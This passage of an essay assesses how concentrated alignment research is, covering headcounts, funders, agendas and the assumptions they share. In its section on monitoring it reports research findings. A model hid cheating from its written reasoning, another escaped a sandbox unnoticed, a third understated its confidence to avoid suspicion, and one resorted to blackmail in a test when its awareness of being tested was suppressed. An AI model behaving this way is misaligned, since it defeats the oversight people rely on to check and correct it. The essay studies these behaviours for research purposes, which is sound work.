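The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page gives an even broader count. It lists 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one US author, 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The Observatory's *How we define AI safety* includes any research on making AI systems work as intended "with minimal adverse side effects", so a paper on keeping a medical scanner accurate in a new hospital could qualify. The total is a poor guide to how many people work on alignment,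 but it shows that the field can look tiny or large depending on which accurate count is cited.

### Work that conferences miss

Alignment researchers publish many of their results as preprints, blog posts and company reports, so conference papers leave out much of their work. Arb Research notes that much of OpenAI's public safety work now appears in the 60-page documents the company releases with new models.

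Control is the clearest example. Silva found two papers on it in six years of conferences, while the *Shallow review* lists 22 outputs in a single year. Control work is appearing outside conferences, so conference data make it look as if almost nobody works on it. Preprints also outnumber conference papers. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of the field's history up to June 2026, counts 351 preprints in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025, roughly three times Silva's conference total for 2025.

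The *Shallow review* has problems too. According to its *Methodology* page, the same work can appear under several agendas, the categories changed from the previous year, and automated sorting of links systematically missed things, so the team sorted them again by hand. The number of links rose from about 300 in 2024 to about 800 in 2025. Arb Research attributes the rise to a more thorough search as well as to growth in the field, which it estimates at about 20% a year. That rate would account for only about 60 of the 500 extra links.

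Readers also found outright errors in the review. Someone from AE Studio, a company that looks for overlooked alignment ideas, pointed out that the review listed three of the company's outputs with correct links but titles that did not exist. A critique in the same entry also seemed to be invented, and its link was a placeholder. The reader suspected that a language model had introduced the errors and could not tell how many other entries had similar ones. Wrong titles on real links don't change the number of outputs, but invented entries would.

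### How many people

An estimate from September 2025 is that the field has about 600 full-time technical staff, up from about 300 in 2022, and another 500 people in policy, advocacy and similar work. Its compiler used an AI search tool to find organisations, visited their websites and guessed the number of staff at each.

The guesses for the large AI companies are the most doubtful, at 40 people for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work "in some sense" on what it calls iterative alignment, adjusting a trained model until its answers improve. Most of them belong to company teams that also make chatbots more useful. Including them would nearly double the field, and there is no agreed rule for which of them count.

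Other evidence about company staff is only approximate. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up under 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies, and under 1% at one of them. At a company of 2,000 people, under 5% could mean any number below 100. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) suggests that the companies' safety staff might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people.

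The September 2025 estimate also leaves out academics who do relevant work without calling it AI safety, as a reader objected. It counts Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40, which inflates the total. Six hundred is a reasonable figure for staff at organisations that specialise in safety, but too low for everyone who does safety work.

### Employers and newcomers

Staff are not very concentrated among the specialised organisations. Counting Apart Research once, the five largest employers on the list have about 31% of the staff, and the effective number of employers is about 30. Adding 500 of the iterative alignment staff, spread evenly over five companies, would lower the effective number to about 15.

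Authorship of conference papers follows a similar pattern. Of roughly 2,300 safety papers at the three conferences, 107 had an author from Google DeepMind, 74 from OpenAI and 51 from Anthropic. MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, led the most papers, with 48. Only about 600 of the papers had any link to the safety organisations and funders that the compilers tracked.

Most of the recent growth in safety papers at these conferences comes from outside the tracked organisations and funders. In 2019, five of the nine papers were linked to one of them, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Papers without such a link rose from four to 804, which accounts for 85% of the increase. The compilers estimate that they missed about a tenth of the affiliations, far too few to change the result.

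The newcomers make the field harder to count, because a classifier that uses only abstracts can't easily distinguish people who have changed what they study from machine-learning researchers who now describe their work on robustness or training as safety. They also make the field harder for a single funder to influence, because many probably have other funding and would be less affected than a specialised organisation if one safety funder changed its priorities.

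### Who pays

Acknowledgements in papers suggest that one funder dominates. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is credited in 120 safety papers at the three conferences. The next most credited philanthropic funders are the Long-Term Future Fund, with ten papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with eight. Counting only these three, the effective number of funders is 1.3.

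Grant records show a wider spread. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists individual grants worth $764 million between 2005 and June 2026. Open Philanthropy gave 23% of this, the UK's AI Security Institute 21%, the philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund 19%, and the British research agency ARIA 10%. The effective number of funders is about 7. Using Open Philanthropy's published yearly totals instead of its individual grants raises its share to about a third and lowers the effective number to about 5.

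Some of this spread is less useful to researchers than it looks. Most of the UK institute's $159 million was a budget for the government's own team, so outsiders could not simply apply for it. Government funding is also recent, and philanthropists provided nearly all the money until 2023. Open Philanthropy accounts for about 43% of the philanthropic grants. Its yearly giving to technical safety peaked at $82 million in 2021 and was about $28 million in 2024.

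These figures leave out what AI companies pay their own researchers, which may well be the field's largest source of money, and about $268 million that investors have put into safety and security start-ups.

Grants and papers are concentrated on different agendas. Interpretability is the largest topic at the conferences, but grants recorded specifically for it total only about $1 million, though Goodfire, a company that specialises in it, has raised $50 million from investors. Control is one of the smallest agendas by number of conference papers, but Redwood Research, which developed it, received about $32 million from Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund between 2021 and 2023. Some of that money paid for earlier work on other topics.

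## Is alignment research dangerously concentrated?

The concentration of alignment research on a few topics would matter little if the neglected topics were unlikely to produce useful results. Alignment researchers disagree about whether that is the case and about how much time they have to find out.

### Working where progress is visible

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the researcher John Wentworth argues that most alignment researchers are subject to the streetlight effect, working on problems because they are easy, whether or not solving them would help humanity survive AI much smarter than people.

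His main explanation is selection, which he illustrates with two imaginary newcomers, Alice and Bob, who finish the same training programme. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows even when something has tampered with the sensors people rely on. She learns why the problem is hard, realises she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob spends those months on debate, in which two AIs argue and a person judges, and gets some toy results. Funders can see that Bob is making progress on something, but not whether it matters, so they keep paying him.

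Selection of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose that each year 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on tractable ones, and that 80% of the people on hard problems give up, compared with 20% of the others. The field settles at about 62 people on hard problems and 250 on tractable ones, even though newcomers have no preference.

Wentworth grants that the easy problems could also be the right ones. Selection would draw the same crowd to them either way, so the crowding is not evidence that they are the wrong ones. The shrinking share of papers on agent foundations fits his model, but it would also fit a field that had correctly lost interest in theory. He makes the case against particular agendas in other essays.

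Wentworth also thinks individual researchers flinch from hard problems. A third newcomer, Carol, glimpses the core of one, sees no way to start, and turns to something easier, then finds a reason why the easier work is useful. This is difficult to test, because Wentworth expects anyone who flinches to have a reason, and researchers who chose easier work for good reasons would offer reasons too. One later reviewer of the post called it armchair psychologizing.

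Other researchers reply that progress on a hard problem may not look like progress at first, and that people once made the same charge against neural networks. Many language specialists thought these programs matched patterns without understanding anything, so making them bigger was not progress towards intelligence. They were partly right, since early networks failed at simple reasoning, but the networks turned out to be a large part of the solution.

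The analogy is limited because researchers could show that neural networks worked on public tests such as ImageNet, while nobody can yet test an AI far more capable than its makers. Neural networks were also once a minority approach, so their history is at least as good a reason to protect today's minority approaches as to trust the dominant one.

The same reviewer argues that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible, because people should work where they can make progress. Whether that is right depends on whether success requires solving every problem or only one. Suppose it requires solving both a tractable problem, which the field has a 90% chance of solving, and a hard one, with a 5% chance. The overall chance is 4.5%. Making the tractable problem certain to be solved raises it to 5%, while raising the hard problem's chance to 10% raises it to 9%. If solving either problem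 would be enough, the overall chance is already above 90%, and more work on the hard problem would barely change it. Wentworth thinks alignment has bottlenecks that everyone must get through, and his critics are less sure that anyone knows what they are.

An organiser of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth considers an exception to the general decline, agreed that theory is neglected but defended mainstream research. The organiser argued that research on debate is vital, that demonstrations of AI misbehaviour influence policy more than long essays do, and that any good theory of deep learning will need the experiments mainstream researchers are running. I find this persuasive about the value of mainstream work as a whole, but it doesn't show what one more person would add, which is what funders need to know.

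### Whether researchers' efforts add up

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organisations, has nearly the opposite complaint, that alignment researchers' efforts do not add up. He says each leading figure tends to have a separate vision, and some have worked on theirs for years without getting anyone else to join. On this account the field has too little convergence, like the study of electricity before Franklin.

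Adding researchers raises the odds that somebody succeeds, even if they can't build on one another's work. If 20 researchers each have an independent 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 46%, and with 40 researchers it is 70%. But extra people can't shorten the time that any one vision takes, so Soares's complaint matters most if time is short.

The usual reply is that some agendas do support many groups. Interpretability and scalable oversight have both grown quickly, with separate teams using one another's tools. A direction that attracts nobody for many years may also just be unproductive, but this argument is weaker than it sounds because, under Wentworth's selection model, hard problems lose people whether or not they are worth solving.

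Interpretability also shows that many groups can work on an agenda without reaching consistent results. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams that mapped the concepts inside the same AI produced different maps. Discovering this took several teams, which is a benefit of crowding that Soares's complaint leaves out.

### Agendas that could fail together

Spreading people over many agendas offers less protection if the agendas share an assumption. Two assumptions are especially common in alignment research. The first is that people can read a model's reasoning, because current models write out many of their intermediate steps before they act. Companies use a second AI to check this text for signs of trouble, and monitoring and control rely heavily on it. The second is that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it doesn't, a good result in a safety evaluation is little evidence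 that the model is safe.

Suppose a company has three safeguards that each miss 20% of dangerous actions. If the misses are independent, all three fail together 0.8% of the time. Now suppose that in 10% of cases the model's reasoning is unreadable and all three fail. In the remaining cases, each independently misses one action in nine. Each safeguard still misses 20% overall, so testing them one by one would not reveal the difference, but all three now fail together about 10% of the time, roughly 13 times as often.

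Google has described how a model's written reasoning can become a less reliable record of its cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, discuss a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Wording about cheating fell by 61%, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If cheating rose by 26%, then for every 100 cases at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before.

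Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. If every company followed that rule, it would remove only one of the threats to the assumption. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's new Astra model would do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of steps. Several alignment research agendas depend on that design choice, but alignment researchers did not make it.

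The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that monitoring is getting harder across several models. Its researchers warned of this in May 2026 in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which drew on interviews with 25 experts. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported that many of the properties monitors depend on were weakening, some of them faster than expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures:

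- GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing out any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes.
- Recent models were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
- Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to get out of a weakly protected simulated sandbox, an isolated environment, while a monitor watched its actions but not its reasoning. It got out unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

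The last figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The second result comes from models that researchers had told to hide things, so it doesn't show how often models do this unprompted. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

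The assumption about tests is also in doubt. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, evidence from inside the model linked a belief that it was in a test to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour. An older experiment, described by Astral Codex Ten, gives some idea. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in a test that tempted it to, but it did so 7% of the time when researchers suppressed its internal signs of suspecting the test was fake. Suppression may also have disturbed other things in the model, so 7% is only a rough guide to the effect of awareness.

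Companies know about these weaknesses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges, as limits of its own argument, that test awareness may be more common and its models' covert abilities stronger than the company believes. The researchers who depend on the two assumptions are also the ones measuring how those assumptions are weakening, which suggests the field is not blind to its shared risks. But these measurements don't provide an alternative. Interpretability is the obvious candidate because it doesn't depend on what a model writes, but when people suggested it as a substitute in September 2026, experts said it was not good enough yet.

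### Companies and one social circle

Researchers who share employers and friends may come to share assumptions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field that moved away from universities, partly because the best models belong to companies, and settled around those companies and a few non-profits in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Many of the funders have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible per dollar. Coefficient Giving, the largest, has given over $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on "navigating transformative AI", a broader category than alignment research. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the criticism more credible.

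Company employment affects what researchers choose to study. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before publication, and that most of their comments were about how the papers would look. People avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. Wentworth argues that companies also favor safety strategies that suit their goals. In his example, a chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI hears from two safety thinkers, one of whom rules out racing, and bases company policy on the views of the other, which might permit it. The reviewer who rejected most of Wentworth's post agreed that such incentives are real.

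The social circle around alignment research may also cause problems. Critics of research on AI scheming say that a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers. They compare this work to research on ape language 50 years ago, when enthusiasts read too much into what they saw. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blamed the surge in interpretability research on the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover methods already known in language research.

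People inside the circle say it is efficient. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier "is like three years in the rest of the world". Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research team, said that vetting a stranger takes far more effort than hiring someone he already knows. Both points are true, but they only explain how a field quickly answers questions it has already chosen. In Azoulay and colleagues' study, outsiders brought in useful ideas that the insiders had not.

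The circle of insiders also makes up a shrinking share of the field, since most of the recent growth in safety papers came from outside it. But newcomers can still copy the insiders' choice of topics, and most have chosen popular ones.

### The case for concentrating

If the roughly 600 technical staff at specialised organisations were spread evenly over the 74 agendas in Arb Research's list, each agenda would have about eight people. If every agenda needed 15 people before it worked, like the approach in the earlier example, all of them would be too small. Some need far fewer, since one person can do theory alone, but training and studying large models takes a team.

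Researchers may also converge on a problem because the evidence points to it. Wentworth noted in an interview that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano had started from very different places but ended up working on basically the same problem of how minds form abstract concepts. He took this as a sign that the problem was the right one. His argument is stronger if the three reached the problem independently than if they had been reading one another's work, as people in a small field usually do. Anyone who accepts it for theorists should also accept that the many researchers working on interpretability may have good reasons for choosing it.

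A short deadline is probably the best reason to concentrate research. According to Astral Codex Ten, alignment researchers once hoped for a complete mathematical theory of agents, or for formal proofs about how an AI will behave, but they are not on track to get either before highly capable agents arrive, so they will have to use the tools that exist.

The twenty-researcher example can show how much a deadline should matter. Suppose the stronger approach is ready to use, but the weaker one may not be ready in time.

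| Chance that the slow approach is ready in time | Best split (ready and slow) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13 and 7 | 0.670 |
| 50% | 15 and 5 | 0.621 |
| 25% | 17 and 3 | 0.602 |
| 10% | 19 and 1 | 0.594 |

Putting everyone on the ready approach gives 0.593. At a 25% chance of having enough time, the best plan still keeps three people on the slow approach, but they add less than one percentage point. A funder who believes these figures could ignore the slow approach without much harm.

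The result changes if the ready approach can never have more than a 5% chance of success, instead of 60%, while the slow approach still has a 25% chance of being ready in time. The best split is then 9 on the ready approach and 11 on the slow one, which gives a 10.9% chance of success, compared with 4.9% if everyone works on the ready approach. Someone who shares Wentworth's low opinion of current methods should therefore want a broad portfolio even with a short deadline, while someone who thinks current methods are decent should not worry much about concentration. Most of the disagreement over the portfolio is about how well the popular agendas will work on much more capable AI.

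AI's recent success in mathematics may also speed up the slow approaches, since much of the neglected work in alignment is mathematical. But agent foundations researchers are still trying to work out what to prove, and AI has so far helped less with that.

### Does the field correct itself?

A field can concentrate safely if it notices its mistakes quickly. Interpretability, the largest topic at the conferences, provides some evidence on whether alignment research does, because its main method failed publicly.

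Neural networks are hard to interpret because their individual units don't correspond to individual concepts. In 2023 researchers made progress with sparse autoencoders, small networks that translate a model's internal activity into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. They hoped each number would represent one concept, and early results on tiny models were striking. According to Astral Codex Ten, tens of millions of dollars followed.

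In 2024 and 2025 the method disappointed people. Techniques that had worked on tiny models failed on full-size ones, and a number that seemed to track the concept of God might rise for any vaguely awe-inspiring text. For practical jobs such as detecting lies, the method generally did no better than simpler ones such as linear probes. A linear probe averages a model's activity over many examples of a concept and checks whether new activity points the same way. At the end of 2025 Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its work on reverse-engineering models.

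Researchers then spread out over several methods. In one, they train an AI to describe another model's internal activity in plain English. Anthropic used this method on its Mythos model, which had accidentally come across an answer key. The company found that Mythos was deliberately reporting low confidence in its correct answer because high confidence would look suspicious. But the describing model fills gaps with guesses, and nobody can see how it produces its descriptions. If a company trains a model to stop showing alarming signs, the model may move its misbehaviour into patterns the describing model can't interpret.

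The correction in interpretability took two or three years, compared with about seven for the BACE1 drugs in Alzheimer's research. It was faster because interpretability experiments take weeks and researchers could compare an elaborate method with a simple one on the same task. Alignment research on future AI has no such comparison, so a mistake there could last much longer.

The correction also stayed within one agenda. Researchers changed their tools but kept working on interpretability, and many of the new tools came from the same company. The new methods are better at answering practical questions, but they largely give up on explaining how models work. Wentworth could reasonably see this as another move towards easier problems. But he has been less critical of interpretability than of other popular agendas, saying that it might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the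 field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. His objection to interpretability, the largest topic in the field, is therefore mostly that there is too little time.

### Attempts to widen the portfolio

AE Studio, a software consultancy with about 150 staff, looks for overlooked alignment ideas. It reasoned that researchers have explored only a small part of the possible approaches, so the popular agendas may be better than similar approaches but worse than unexplored ones. The company published ten ideas and offered small prizes for more.

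If ten ideas each have an independent 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 18%. If each has a 0.2% chance, that falls to 2%. Nobody has a good way to tell beforehand whether the chance is 2% or 0.2%, so the case for many small bets depends on a guess about how good the ideas are.

AE Studio's list also shows how difficult it is to move beyond familiar research areas. Five of the ten ideas draw on neuroscience or brain–computer interfaces, which the company already worked on. They include studying how the brain produces empathy in order to build it into AI, and using signals from people's brains to train models. Four others are ways to bring in people or money, such as starting safety companies and lobbying governments. Only one, AI systems with provable safety properties, is a technical approach from outside the company's own field. It is sensible for a company to work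 on what it knows best, but a broad portfolio would need many such companies with different backgrounds. So far, the work has led to only a handful of published outputs, and no agenda has drawn a large following.

Governments could fund a wider variety of alignment research than a single company can. The UK's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists the Alignment Project among AISI's research funding programmes. Public money can reach academics outside the circle that Transformer describes, who would not think to apply to a philanthropist in California. Whether it reaches neglected agendas depends on who reviews the applications. A panel of established alignment researchers might well mark down novel proposals, as the medical reviewers in Boudreau and colleagues' study did. A funder who wants variety could reserve a share of the money for agendas with few researchers,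 as public funders did for neglected proteins.

Wentworth thinks alignment research needs people at about the level of a physicist with a doctorate. He thinks training programmes instead recruit mostly from university effective altruism clubs, whose members lack the skill to see a way into the hard problems. He would also have the new recruits form a community mostly separate from the current one. The critical reviewer replied that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people in MATS, one of these programmes, and found little insight in a proposal to recruit smarter people.

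The second half of his proposal has better support. Groups split into partly separate pairs did better in Derex and Boyd's remedy game. ILIAD already gives theorists a place to meet, and keeping a small theory community going costs little compared with training large models. But the groups in that game did well because the pairs eventually shared what they had found. Theorists who stopped talking to experimenters would lose that benefit and have no way to learn that they were wrong.
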